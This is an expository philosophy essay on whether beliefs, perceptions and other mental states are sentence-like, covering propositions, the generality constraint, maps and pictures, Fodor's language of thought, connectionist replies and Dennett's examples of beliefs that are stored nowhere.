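# Propositional attitudes and nonconceptual content: whether beliefs, perceptions and emotions are like sentences

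## What does it mean for a mental state to be like a sentence?

Propositional attitudes are the mental states that people report with sentences like "Pia believes that the shop is open" and "Tom hopes that the rain will stop". Each report names a person and an attitude, then gives a complete sentence after the word "that". Many philosophers have taken this grammar as a guide to the mind. They hold that to believe or to hope is to stand in some relation to what the sentence after "that" expresses. This view works well for much of everyday life. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, anyone who knows this will predict that Jay will stay at home. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* points out that people reason about one another like this all the time and without effort.

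Other mental states are less obviously like sentences. A driver takes in a crowded junction at a glance, a dog finds its way home, and a man still fears a spider he knows is harmless. Whether the states involved are like sentences depends on what the comparison means, and philosophers have used it to make several different claims.

### Attitudes and what they are about

An intentional state is a state that is about something. "Intentional" in this sense does not mean "deliberate". The content of the state is what it represents, or how it represents the world as being. If Pia believes that the cup is empty, her belief is about the cup, and its content is that the cup is empty.

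That content is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. Crawford (2005) observes in *Propositions* that when an English speaker says "Snow is white" and a French speaker says "La neige est blanche", there is a clear sense in which they have said the same thing, and if both are sincere, they also believe the same thing. They used different sentences, so what they share can't be a sentence. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, and people can take different stances towards the same one. For example, Bellarmine may fear that the earth moves while Pia hopes that it does.

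The grammar of these reports is not a perfect guide, though. If "that the earth moves" were simply a name for a proposition, then Bellarmine, who fears that the earth moves, should fear a proposition, and presumably no proposition frightens him. The philosopher Arthur Prior raised this puzzle. Some philosophers have answered it while still holding that belief and fear relate people to propositions, and others have concluded that "that"-clauses are not names.

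Belief and desire differ in direction of fit, that is, in whether the state is supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to match the state. If Pia believes that there is milk in the fridge and there is none, her belief is mistaken and she should change it. If she wants there to be milk in the fridge and there is none, her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and she can satisfy it by buying some. The proposition is the same in both cases. Maps can also differ in direction of fit. Greenberg, in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, contrasts a road map, which people use to describe how a city is, with an urban planner's map, which describes how it should be. So a state can have a direction of fit without being like a sentence.

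Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. This belief is dispositional, meaning that the person has it even when not thinking of it, and it shows in what they would do, say or infer. An occurrent attitude is active at the time, as when someone looks at a medal table and judges that France has won more medals than Australia. Desires can also be dispositional or occurrent. A woman may want for months to propose to her partner but seldom think about it, until one evening the desire becomes active and leads her to propose. An active attitude need not be conscious, since a desire can influence what someone does without their noticing it. The distinction matters because the comparison with sentences might hold for only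 one kind of attitude. A judgement could occur in the mind as a sentence even if the dispositional belief behind it had a different form, or were not a separate item in the mind at all.

### Concepts and the generality constraint

A concept is a component of thought that a thinker can reuse in many different thoughts. Philosophers often write concepts in capitals. RED, for instance, is part of the thought that the cup is red and the thought that nothing in the fridge is red. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this reuse a requirement, the generality constraint: anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. Someone who can think that the cup is red and the plate is white can also think that the plate is red and the cup is white. It would be strange to meet someone who could think the first two thoughts but not the other two.

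There is a weak and a strong way to read this, and Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, argues that only the strong one gives a reason to think that thoughts have parts. Read weakly, the constraint describes a pattern in what people are able to think. Read strongly, it also explains the pattern: a person can think that the cup is red because she can think of the cup and can think of a thing as red, and these are separate abilities that she can combine with others. One can imagine a creature that fitted the pattern by coincidence, with each thought a trick of its own. But it would then be a mystery why a creature that had just learned to think of the cup as red could at once think of the plate as red too. (Heck also mentions work by Jacob Beck suggesting that the usual version of the constraint, on which concepts recombine without any restriction, asks too much.)

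### What propositions might be

Philosophers agree on the roles propositions are supposed to play but disagree about what propositions are. One view starts from possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. The proposition that the cup is red is the set of all worlds in which the cup is red. This makes the logic simple. The proposition that the cup is red and the plate is white is the overlap of two such sets, and the proposition that the cup is not red is the set of all worlds in which it is not red. On this view, the proposition that the cup is red has no parts that correspond to "cup" or "red".

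But sets of worlds are too coarse. "The cup is not red and the plate is not red" and "It is false that the cup or the plate is red" are built differently but are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express one proposition. That may be tolerable, but Crawford points out a consequence for mathematics that is harder to accept. Every mathematical truth is true in all possible worlds, so there is only one such proposition to believe, and a child who believes that 5 + 5 = 10 thereby believes that arithmetic is incomplete, a theorem of advanced logic. Robert Stalnaker, the best-known defender of the possible-worlds view of belief, has worked hard to soften this result but has not persuaded most philosophers.

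On a second view, which descends from Bertrand Russell, propositions have a structure and are made up of the objects and properties they are about. The proposition that Maggie is cooking is the ordered pair <Maggie, cooking>, with Maggie herself as a constituent. This view distinguishes the two mathematical beliefs, because they have different constituents. But it treats "George Eliot is a novelist" and "Mary Ann Evans is a novelist" as the same proposition, because George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans, even though it seems someone could believe one and doubt the other. Russell's followers have replies, and the debate is still open.

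The German logician Gottlob Frege also thought that propositions have structure, but he took their parts to be ways of thinking of things, which philosophers now often call concepts. In his example, the Babylonians had one way of thinking of the evening star and another of the morning star, and did not know that both were Venus. On Frege's view, they could believe something of the evening star and disbelieve it of the morning star without contradicting themselves. But somebody might also believe that lawyers are wealthy and doubt that attorneys are, so the two sentences would have to express different propositions, even though they seem to mean the same. No account of what a "way of thinking" is has yet withstood criticism.

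Crawford suspects that none of these theories tells us what propositions really are. For example, there seems to be no reason why the proposition about Maggie should be <Maggie, cooking> rather than <cooking, Maggie>. It seems better to treat the theories as rival ways of modelling propositions. Heck argues that the choice between models is not just a matter of convenience, and compares it to measuring temperature. We measure temperature with ordinary numbers because their order matches the relation of hotter to colder. Other labels could also have distinguished the temperatures, but they would have made that relation look arbitrary. Likewise, structured contents are justified if their structure helps to explain how one thought relates to another, as the generality constraint suggests it does for beliefs.

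### Three claims and a red cup

Someone who calls a mental state sentence-like may be making any of three claims. The truth claim is that the state's content can be true or false, as a proposition is. The concept claim is that the content consists of concepts that the subject has. The format claim is that the state encodes its content in parts that combine as words do in a sentence. Philosophers have often conflated these claims. Jerry Fodor did the most to develop the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses inner symbols that combine like words. He inferred that beliefs have a linguistic form from the fact that their contents are propositions. This step from the truth claim to the format claim needs an argument.

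Suppose a red cup is to the left of a white plate on a table. We could record the scene with the sentence "The red cup is to the left of the plate", with a map, or with a colour photograph. The map would show the table from above and to scale, with a red square for the cup, a white circle for the plate and a legend to explain them. All three records are marks on paper, and Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, deliberately confines her argument to physical maps. But we can imagine three people who each hold the scene in mind in a state that works like one of these records, and ask which of the claims is true of each state.

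The sentence easily passes the truth test. The map seems to pass too, since anyone who finds the cup on the right will say that the map is wrong. The photograph is a harder case because of an argument by Tim Crane, which Camp discusses. Crane argues that truth is all or nothing while accuracy comes in degrees, and that pictures can be accurate but not true. A photograph with a slight orange cast does seem less accurate but not exactly false. Camp thinks the contrast has some merit, but she adds that people judge maps for truth as well as accuracy, and that it is often at least as natural to judge a whole book for accuracy as for truth, though a book consists of sentences. If the truth claim requires only that a state can represent the world correctly or incorrectly, all three records pass.

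The usual test for concepts is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) calls the conceptual constraint, that a description of what someone thinks should use only concepts the person has. A description in terms of particle physics would misrepresent a woman's belief that her car is in the driveway, even if physics correctly explains what makes the belief true, because she does not think of it that way. By this test, a toddler without the concept PLATE cannot believe exactly what the sentence about the cup expresses. Someone who uses the map needs to know what the square and the circle stand for. But the map also fixes the gap between cup and plate at, say, 23 centimetres, and a person could presumably reach across that gap without any concept of that distance. The photograph records one exact shade of red, the shape of a chip on the rim and much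 else that few people have concepts for. Philosophers still dispute whether someone could see all this without the concepts, a question Evans raised about shades of colour.

The concept claim is also ambiguous, as Heck pointed out. It may be about what a subject needs to be in the state, or about what kind of content the state has. Suppose a baby and her mother both look at the cup. The baby's experience could in principle have the same content as her mother's belief, even though only the mother needs concepts to be in her state. The view that a subject doesn't need concepts to perceive is called the state view. The content view makes the stronger claim that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content.

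The sentence's format sets it apart. "Is red" leaves a gap that "the cup" fills, and the two cannot swap roles. The whole sentence can then go inside a larger one, after "not" or "if" or on one side of an "or". One can draw a map with the cup on the right, but, as Heck observes of maps in general, no map is simply the negation of another or the disjunction of two others. Leaving something out also has a different effect on a map. Rescorla, in *Predication and cartographic representation*, discusses the intuition that if a map has no marker for some feature at a place, the map represents that place as lacking the feature. If the legend includes forks and the plan shows none, a reader will conclude that there are none on the table, whereas the sentence about the cup and the plate leaves open whether there are any. Sliding the red square across the page changes the cup's represented position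 relative to everything else on the table at once, while a written list would need a separate correction for each relation.

The photograph, too, lacks anything like a subject and a predicate. One could turn it into a sentence by dividing it into tiny squares and stating the colour of each, and Camp grants that this enormous sentence would carry enough information to rebuild the picture. But very many other sentences would do the same, because the squares could be listed in any order and nothing in the photograph corresponds to the order chosen. Heck makes this point about maps and visual experience, and concludes that sentence structure explains nothing in such cases.

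| How the scene is held | Can it be true or false? | Must the subject have the concepts? | Is the format sentence-like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a sentence | Yes | Yes: RED, CUP, LEFT OF, PLATE | Yes |
| As a map | Yes, though people also grade maps for accuracy | For the markers, yes; for exact distances, apparently not | No, though its markers are conventional, as words are |
| As a photograph | It can be right or wrong; whether it can be "true" is disputed | Apparently not, but this is disputed | No |

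There is some reason to think that people have mental states like the map. Heck thinks the evidence is strong for "cognitive maps", inner maps of one's surroundings, and describes a familiar experience that fits it, in which someone knows how to get somewhere but can give directions only by imagining the route.

Other examples also show that one of these claims can be true of a state when another is false. Some linguists suppose that an English speaker's brain contains the rules of English grammar. If it does, and it encodes them in strings of symbols, such a rule could be true of English and sentence-like in format even if the speaker lacked every concept needed to state it. A map isn't sentence-like in format, but it can carry the sort of distinctions that interested Frege. Camp's example is a map of the night sky with separate markers for the Morning Star and the Evening Star. And loving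 Sally presumably involves some way of thinking of her, though love, unlike a belief about her, is neither true nor false.

### If propositions are sets of worlds

On the possible-worlds view, a proposition is just a set of possible worlds. As Stalnaker himself concluded, anything with truth conditions then has a proposition as its content. This includes the map of the table and the photograph, since each fits some possible worlds and rules out others. The truth claim therefore holds of all these states, but we learn very little about any of them from it, which threatens to make much of this discussion pointless.

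The claim about concepts is harder to defend if the content of a mental state is a set of possible worlds. Such a set does not have RED or CUP among its parts, and philosophers specify it using technical notions, such as that of a possible world, which few believers have. On this view, all content is therefore nonconceptual, including the content of belief, which was supposed to be the model case of conceptual content. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concluded that this makes the notion of nonconceptual content "theoretically uninteresting".

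Stalnaker has reasons for tolerating this. People take for granted countless things they have never considered, and the answer to a riddle often seems right the moment one thinks of it. If a person's whole state of belief is a set of possible worlds, she believes whatever is true in all of them, and she doesn't need a separate item in her head for each belief. This account fits dispositional beliefs rather well, but it fits the examples of the child and the incompleteness of arithmetic rather badly.

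Someone who takes contents to be sets of possible worlds can still hold the state view, on which mental states differ in whether a person needs certain concepts to be in them. José Luis Bermúdez objects that this doesn't explain why only beliefs should require concepts if beliefs and perceptions have the same kind of content. One could instead adopt a finer notion of content, with parts and structure, for the states where that structure explains something, or turn to format. Camp argues that the questions about maps and propositions return as questions about format anyway, since on the possible-worlds view the differences between a sentence, a map and a picture have to come from the form in which each presents its information.

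So whether mental states are like sentences is worth asking only about finer notions of content or about format, and either way the question is partly empirical. Whether people's beliefs meet the strong form of the generality constraint depends on how their abilities to think are structured. Even if beliefs do meet it, a further argument is needed to show that only inner sentences would explain why.

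## Why think that beliefs are sentences stored in the head?

Jerry Fodor tried to supply that further argument. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987), he argued that people think in an inner language, which philosophers call Mentalese. Its words and sentences are physical states of the brain that have meanings. Mentalese isn't English, and a creature that cannot speak might have it too.

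The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out Jerry Fodor's account of belief. Pia believes that there is milk in the fridge if and only if she stands in the right relation to an inner representation that means that there is milk in the fridge. The relation consists in the role the representation plays in her mental life, for example which inferences start from it and how it combines with her desires to produce action. Philosophers say that a representation with this role is in the "belief box", a phrase that goes back to Stephen Schiffer. If Pia merely wants there to be milk in the fridge, the same inner sentence is in her desire box. The boxes are a metaphor, but Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that defenders of the view mean it literally when they speak of sentences written in the head.

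On this account, to believe something is to have an item in the head with that meaning, and the item has parts that combine as words do. The first claim could be true without the second, since a brain might have one unstructured signal for "the cup is red" and an unrelated one for "the plate is red". Fodor's main arguments are for the second claim.

Fodor also accepted from the start that some beliefs are not stored as sentences. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few had an inner sentence about it before somebody asked. He therefore limited his theory to what he called core cases, in which a belief causes something as an episode in a mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Daniel Dennett has argued that the exceptions extend beyond those Fodor allowed.

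### How the shape of a symbol can drive a valid step

Fodor was struck that thoughts tend to cause other thoughts that follow from them. Someone who believes that the cup is red and the plate is white will readily conclude that the cup is red. The first belief causes the second, which must be true if the first is. This match between causation and logic would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing explained it.

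Computers show how this could come about. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, describe a very simple machine that writes symbols on a tape. Whenever a string of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. Suppose that the tape reads:

RED(CUP) & WHITE(PLATE)

The machine finds the "&", copies whatever stands to the left of it and writes RED(CUP). This requires detecting only the shape of a mark, not understanding what a cup is. Yet the step never leads from a truth to a falsehood, because in this code a sentence formed with "&" is true only if both sides are true. The same operation works on any two sentences joined by "&", however long they are. This would explain why a person who can draw the inference about cups can also draw it about whales.

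English grammar does not always follow logic. We cannot infer "John are friends" from "John and Mary are friends", and a red, white and blue flag is not a blue flag. If Mentalese works like the tape, its grammar must follow logic more closely.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this machine with a small network in which exciting a node labelled "A&B" excites another labelled "A". The network makes the same inference, from A&B to A, but it would run in exactly the same way without the labels. The "A" node is also not part of the "A&B" node, so the network would need another connection to get from C&D to C.

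All this shows how reasoning could be mechanical, which was a puzzle, but it doesn't show that human reasoning works this way. The explanation also seems to leave out meaning. If I walk to the grocery store because of the shape of an inner symbol, it doesn't seem to matter that the symbol stands for the grocery store and not the post office. Some philosophers reply that mental computation depends on what symbols mean as well as on their shape, which still allows beliefs to be inner sentences.

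### Productivity and systematicity

The argument from productivity starts from the observation that thought seems to have no upper limit. We can think about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on, until we lose track. A finite brain can't hold a separate item for each of these thoughts, but it can hold a few symbols and a rule for combining them that can be reapplied to its own results.

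The obvious objection is that nobody has infinitely many thoughts. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it contains only a little nesting. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people easily understand "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts one clause inside another. People also do better with hard sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than by their knowledge of the rules. This seems right, but Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that no argument from first principles can show that an unlimited ability underlies a limited performance.

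The argument from systematicity starts from the premise that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the first thought is an inner sentence with the parts JOHN, LOVES and MARY, then the second needs only the same parts in another order. The argument does not assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts. It is close to the strong reading of Evans's generality constraint, on which separate abilities explain the pattern. Fodor goes further and takes those abilities to consist in having physical symbols.

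Another attraction of the view, according to *Language of thought* (Rey 1998), is that it allows for very fine differences between thoughts. Someone who believes that lawyers are wealthy but doubts that attorneys are could have two Mentalese words for the same profession, and only the sentence containing the first word would be in their belief box. The differences that caused trouble for theories of propositions would then be differences between symbols.

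### The challenge to neural networks

In the 1980s many psychologists, known as connectionists, began to model the mind with neural networks, in which large numbers of simple units excite or inhibit one another and learning changes the strengths of the connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionists faced a dilemma. If a network contains symbols with parts, and its operations respond to those parts, it is only a way of building Fodor's machine out of neuron-like units. If not, it cannot explain why thought is systematic.

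They did not claim that a network can't be systematic. One can build a network that represents John's loving Mary only if it can also represent Mary's loving John. But one can just as well build a network that manages the first and not the second, so connectionism does not tell us why every mind we meet is systematic. (One might say something similar about symbols, since a programmer could write a grammar in which JOHN may come only before LOVES. Fodor's explanation needs a well-behaved grammar, and not just any grammar.)

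Paul Smolensky replied that a network can have structured representations whose parts are not physically present in them. His best-known method uses tensor products, which are easiest to see in a small example with made-up numbers. Let John be the pair (5, 5) and Mary the pair (5, −5). Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved (0.8, −0.6). To make John the lover, we multiply each of his numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives 3, 4, 3, 4. Making Mary the beloved gives 4, −3, −4, 3. Adding these together, position by position, gives

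7, 1, −1, 7

and these four activations represent John's loving Mary. No unit or group of units stands for John, but we can get him back. We multiply the first two activations by the numbers for lover and add the results, 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5, and then do the same with the last two, −1 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 5. The answer is (5, 5), which is John. If Mary is the lover and John the beloved, the four activations are 7, 1, 1, −7.

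Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that this is structure only in an extended sense. They said a true constituent must be present whenever the whole is, as "A" is on the tape whenever "A&B" is, and argued that without such constituents Smolensky could not explain why inference is systematic. David Chalmers and others replied that networks can carry out operations that depend on Smolensky's kind of structure without first extracting its parts. Murat Aydede thinks such a network may still count as using Mentalese, because writing symbols side by side is only one way to realise their structure physically.

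Smolensky's reply seems to me to refute the idea that the parts of a thought must lie next to one another in the brain. But he concedes a lot by accepting that thoughts have constituents and that thinking depends on them. He also doesn't explain why brains would use this scheme rather than a less systematic one.

Another reply is that sentences are not the only systematic medium. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson propose that beliefs are relations to inner maps, and Camp has argued that maps combine their parts systematically. A map with the cup on the left and the plate on the right uses markers that could also show them the other way round, so anyone who can make the first map can make the second without using sentences. This is a good objection to inferring Mentalese directly from systematicity.

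The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that logically complex thoughts are a problem for the view that beliefs are like maps. One example is the belief that if the singer does not turn up, either someone else will perform or there will be no concert. No ordinary map has that content, since maps lack "if", "not" and "or". A defender of maps can add logical symbols to them, or accept that some thoughts are in another format. Either way, ordinary maps alone aren't enough for all thought. Many cognitive scientists, including Fodor, have accepted a mixture of formats. But if there is a mixture, the fact that something is a belief doesn't show that it is a sentence.

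### Six properties and the evidence for them

The older arguments relied on very general features of thought. In *The Best Game in Town* (2022), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum turned to experiments instead. They accept that maps and pictures have structure, so they need a stricter notion of a language of thought, which they define by six properties.

1. Discrete constituents: RED can drop out of a representation of a red cup and leave the rest intact. In a photograph, the same patch shows both colour and shape.
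2. Role-filler independence: JOHN is the same symbol whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
3. Predicate-argument structure: a predicate applies to a subject to form something true or false, as in RED(CUP).
4. Logical operators: there are symbols for NOT, AND, OR and IF.
5. Inferential promiscuity: the representations are available for inference, automatically and without the help of a spoken language.
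6. Abstract conceptual content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

A system need not have all six properties, and other formats may share some of them. The paper predicts that the properties will tend to occur together, which would be surprising if there were no language of thought. It looks for them mostly where spoken language is least likely to be responsible for them. Its evidence comes from studies of perception, concept learning, quick reasoning and animals.

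Their main example from concept learning is a 2016 study by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman. Participants learned invented words from examples, such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers compared people's answers with those of models that had different symbols built in. Models that relied on similarity to remembered examples matched people's answers poorly. Models that built everything from a single logical connective did better, and models with separate symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if" did better still. Adding "all" and "some" helped again, but adding more powerful quantifiers did not, so the models that could express the most were not necessarily the best match.

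The reasoning studies use arguments like "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly", which is valid but has a false conclusion. When experimenters ask only whether the conclusion is believable, people take longer to reject "penguins fly" after a valid argument than after an invalid one. The delay occurs even when they are holding other things in memory, which suggests that they register the logical form without trying to.

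In another study, by Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham, participants read that a green circle would mean that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy and a purple pentagon would mean that he was malicious. Then they saw one of the shapes and took the Implicit Association Test, a speeded sorting task meant to pick up attitudes that people don't deliberate about. The results matched the meaning of the shape they had seen. If these attitudes were just associations, "trustworthy" and "malicious" should have cancelled each other out. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this to show that inner symbols operate outside deliberate reasoning. I think it is good evidence against pure association, but weaker evidence for a language of thought independent of English, because the participants were reading English sentences.

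Studies of animals avoid that problem. In the simplest test of reasoning by elimination, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, A and B, and then shows that A is empty. Many animals and two-year-old children then choose B. But they could do this without the thought "A or B". They might think "maybe A" and, separately, "maybe B", and drop the first when they see that A is empty.

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey therefore used two pairs of cups, with one reward hidden in each pair. If cup A turns out to be empty, a subject who thinks "A or B" can conclude that the other cup in the pair, B, has a reward, while a subject who thinks only "maybe A" and "maybe B" has no reason to prefer B to the cups in the other pair. Children of two and a half failed this test, while three- and five-year-olds passed. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial (chance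 was 33%) and did better than the five-year-olds. Olive baboons had more moderate success.

These results are impressive, but it is not clear that they reveal symbols for OR and NOT. Carey herself is sceptical, and she and Brian Leahy have suggested that subjects may simulate one possibility at a time. Against this, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees could pull ropes to get at two boxes. The chimpanzees nearly always pulled both when the boxes were opaque, as if they had both possibilities in mind, but only one when they could see inside. Yet when an experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, chimpanzees and children under four usually put a hand under only one of the two exits.

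There is also evidence of abstract content in still simpler animals. Newly hatched chicks that had seen an object rotate through only 11.25 degrees could later recognise it from other angles just as well as chicks that had seen it rotate fully. Their representation of the object must abstract from the viewing angle, but it doesn't obviously require a subject and a predicate.

### Objections, and two versions of the hypothesis

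*Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (Lupyan, 2023), a sharply critical commentary published with the paper, argues that people are worse at using abstract roles and logical rules than they should be if these abilities were built in. If we think with abstract roles, sorting pictures by who acts and who is acted upon should be easy. But in a task without words, about 40% of participants failed to pick up the distinction in the time they had, and those who did treated some agents as better examples than others. Children under about five find even simple logical rules hard to learn, and adults struggle with "one or the other but not both". Lupyan adds that adults do well in studies like the wudsy one partly because the shapes and colours are easy to name.

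Some of this is less damaging than it looks, because a person can use a distinction without noticing that an experimenter wants her to sort by it, much as speakers use grammar they could not describe. But defenders of the language of thought need to be careful with this reply, because Quilty-Dunn and colleagues already explain young children's failures by limits on memory and self-control. If defenders always treat success as evidence of inner logic and failure as evidence of some other limit, the experiments will never count against their hypothesis.

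Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, objects instead that the conclusions are too modest, though he accepts most of them. On the representational version of the hypothesis, thought involves structured representations. For example, representations of Biden and of being president combine into the judgement that Biden is president. On the computational version, these representations are also the basic units on which the mind computes, like the symbols on the tape. Chalmers thinks the first version is plausible and widely accepted, but he rejects the second.

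In the example from Smolensky's networks, the four activations together represent John's loving Mary and have a recoverable structure, but the network computes with the individual units, and none of these stands for anything by itself. Chalmers also denies that such a network merely implements a symbol system, because it can perform many operations on its patterns that don't correspond to any step with symbols. He suspects that most of the network's abilities come from these operations. His evidence is the success of deep learning in artificial networks, which shows that this sort of computation is powerful, though not that brains use it.

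On Chalmers's reading, none of the six properties requires the computational version. Systematicity doesn't require it either, if Smolensky is right that recoverable structure is enough. The argument about logic and causes supports the computational version only if symbols on a tape are the one plausible way to make valid inference mechanical. That condition fails if networks can do the same with distributed patterns.

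Even the computational version would not show that each belief is a stored sentence. Productivity and systematicity concern which thoughts a person can have, and the experiments concern judgements that people and animals make within minutes, usually about something in front of them. Pia's belief that the shop is open might be stored overnight as part of a map, or in the strengths of many connections that also support her other beliefs, and become a structured judgement only when she wants milk. We have good reason to think that some of our thoughts have parts we can reuse, but to show that each lasting belief is a separate sentence, we would need evidence about how people store beliefs they are not thinking about.

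## What do Dennett's examples show about beliefs that are written nowhere?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that anyone will find such evidence. He thinks that people believe far more than they could store item by item, and that we can truly say what a system believes even when nothing stored in it matches what we say. In his best-known example, Dennett (1981) recalls in *Brainstorms* that the designer of a chess program complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Bringing out the queen, the most powerful piece, in the first few moves is usually a mistake, because the opponent can attack it with weaker pieces and gains time whenever it retreats. The remark was therefore useful to anyone about to play the program, who could expect to chase its queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything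 like "I should get my queen out early".

Dennett told this story in "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. He used it to challenge the idea that believing something requires an explicit representation, a separate item in the system that itself carries the belief's content. An opponent can use the designer's remark to predict the program's play because the remark sums up a pattern that holds across many games. The opponent can also combine it with other ascriptions, such as that the program wants to keep its queen and has noticed a bishop attacking it, to work out roughly what will happen next. None of this requires looking inside the program. Dennett sees no reason to think that people's beliefs correspond any more directly to the processes in their brains.

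### How a program can have information it does not store

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that a chess program could contain no mention of early queen moves and still produce one while running. Suppose it has a rule that, under certain conditions, sets the goal of deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating. If those conditions usually arise in the opening, the machine will regularly write down the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, and the example is no longer interesting. So Cummins stipulates that the machine never writes down anything of the kind. He then describes several ways in which it could still have inexplicit information, which is information that no symbol in the system carries.

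Some of this information lies in the order in which a program does things. Suppose a program for finding faults in circuits never checks the capacitors until it has verified the power supply. Reaching the capacitors then carries the information that the power supply is fine, so the program needs no record of it. Similarly, a chess program might look for moves with its least valuable pieces first, and consider the queen only if it finds nothing acceptable. Its programmer might expect this to keep the queen from moving early. But if the program gives high scores to aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reject every pawn and knight move and turn to the queen much too soon.

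Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions that mention only left turns, right turns and a parked car may take a driver to Cummins's house, but nobody could tell from them where the house is without following them or tracing them on a map. Just as the driver's route depends partly on the streets, a chess program's moves depend partly on its opponents. If the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, good opponents may exploit them in much the same way each time, until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins thinks it is misleading to say that this program thinks it should bring its queen out, since that goal, if it is anyone's, is the opponent's.

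Finally, the program might contain an instruction to deploy the queen early and execute it. Cummins denies that even this machine believes it should deploy its queen early. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it does not represent a rule about stretching. The machine does represent the position of the pieces. It can use that representation as a premise in working out a move and, if it can learn, test it against evidence. It can do neither with the instruction. So for Cummins, the designer's remark is partly right about the program, but it describes information rather than a belief.

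This seems the right verdict on the program, but it is harder to apply to people. Cummins contrasts a novice, who remembers that unplugged appliances don't start and infers that she should check the plug, with an expert who just checks it. He thinks that once a rule has become a mere instruction, the system no longer knows it. But a human repairer can usually explain why he checks the plug, so he has the belief as well as the habit. Dennett's example of a child who can add is closer to the machine. By adding correctly, the child shows that he has caught on that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, but he may be unable to say so, or to understand anyone who does. It isn't obvious whether he believes that the order doesn't matter.

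### Zebras without overcoats

Another example in Dennett's review concerns how many beliefs we have. Dennett guesses that his readers already believed that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although it had never occurred to them. They weren't born believing it, so they must have come to believe it sometime in childhood, but it is hardly plausible that they formed the hypothesis and tested it, even unconsciously.

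Such beliefs are easy to multiply. New York is not on the moon, tweed coats are not made of salt, and a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thought that he could come up with more than a thousand beliefs about salt alone, and arithmetic provides an endless supply. No brain has room for an infinite list. (One could reply that people have fewer beliefs than this suggests. Robert Audi argued in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) that we often mistake a readiness to form a belief for a belief we already have. On that view, a reader may have started to believe the fact about zebras only on reading it.)

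The natural solution is to say that a person stores some beliefs explicitly and tacitly believes whatever she could readily derive from them. Pia may have stored the information that overcoats are clothes and that nobody dresses wild animals, from which she could derive in a moment that wild animals don't wear overcoats. Without the word "readily", anyone who had stored a few axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem that follows from them, which is close to the problem that sets of possible worlds caused. But the word also makes the boundary of tacit belief vague. Most adults presumably believe that 20 + 20 = 40 without having stored it, but it would be odd to say that they believe that 17 × 23 = 391 before they have worked it out.

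Dennett also asks how the derivation would work. The mechanism that does it needs information, such as which stored items bear on a question and why "all cats are black" conflicts with "my cat is brown". If it kept this information in further sentences, it would need another mechanism to consult them, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll made a similar point with a story about a tortoise who accepts an argument's premises but treats the rule that leads to the conclusion as one more premise, and so never has to accept the conclusion. Dennett infers that the brain must hold at least some of its information in a form other than writing. Something besides inner sentences must therefore help guide our thinking, but this doesn't refute Fodor, whose tape machine follows its rule for "&" without a sentence on the tape that states it.

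### Fodor's reply and the queen

Fodor can reply that his claim is restricted to core cases, and that the belief about zebras isn't one because it normally causes nothing. He doesn't have to posit an inner sentence about zebras until somebody asks and the answer occurs to Pia. If she then bets on it, an explicit thought causes the bet, as his slogan requires.

Dennett had already criticised a weaker version of the theory, on which having a belief only requires that one would produce the inner sentence in the right circumstances. That makes the belief a disposition, and Fodor had ridiculed dispositional theories of belief. Dennett's objection is a good one against the claim that every belief is a relation to an actual inner sentence. It is less effective against the restricted claim that whenever a belief causes something, it does so through an inner sentence, because Fodor can hold that claim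 and still allow that some beliefs are mere dispositions.

The queen is a harder test than the zebras. The belief about zebras follows from other things that people believe, but "I should get my queen out early" does not follow from anything the machine represents, as in Cummins's examples of order and surroundings. An engineer who studied the program's ratings and its opponents' habits could predict that the queen would come out early. But the engineer would be making that inference, not the machine, and the conclusion would be about what the machine will do, not what it should do. So the machine doesn't tacitly believe that it should get its queen out early. Nor is this one of Fodor's core cases, since the machine's moves are caused by the low scores for pawns and knights, not by any thought about early queen moves.

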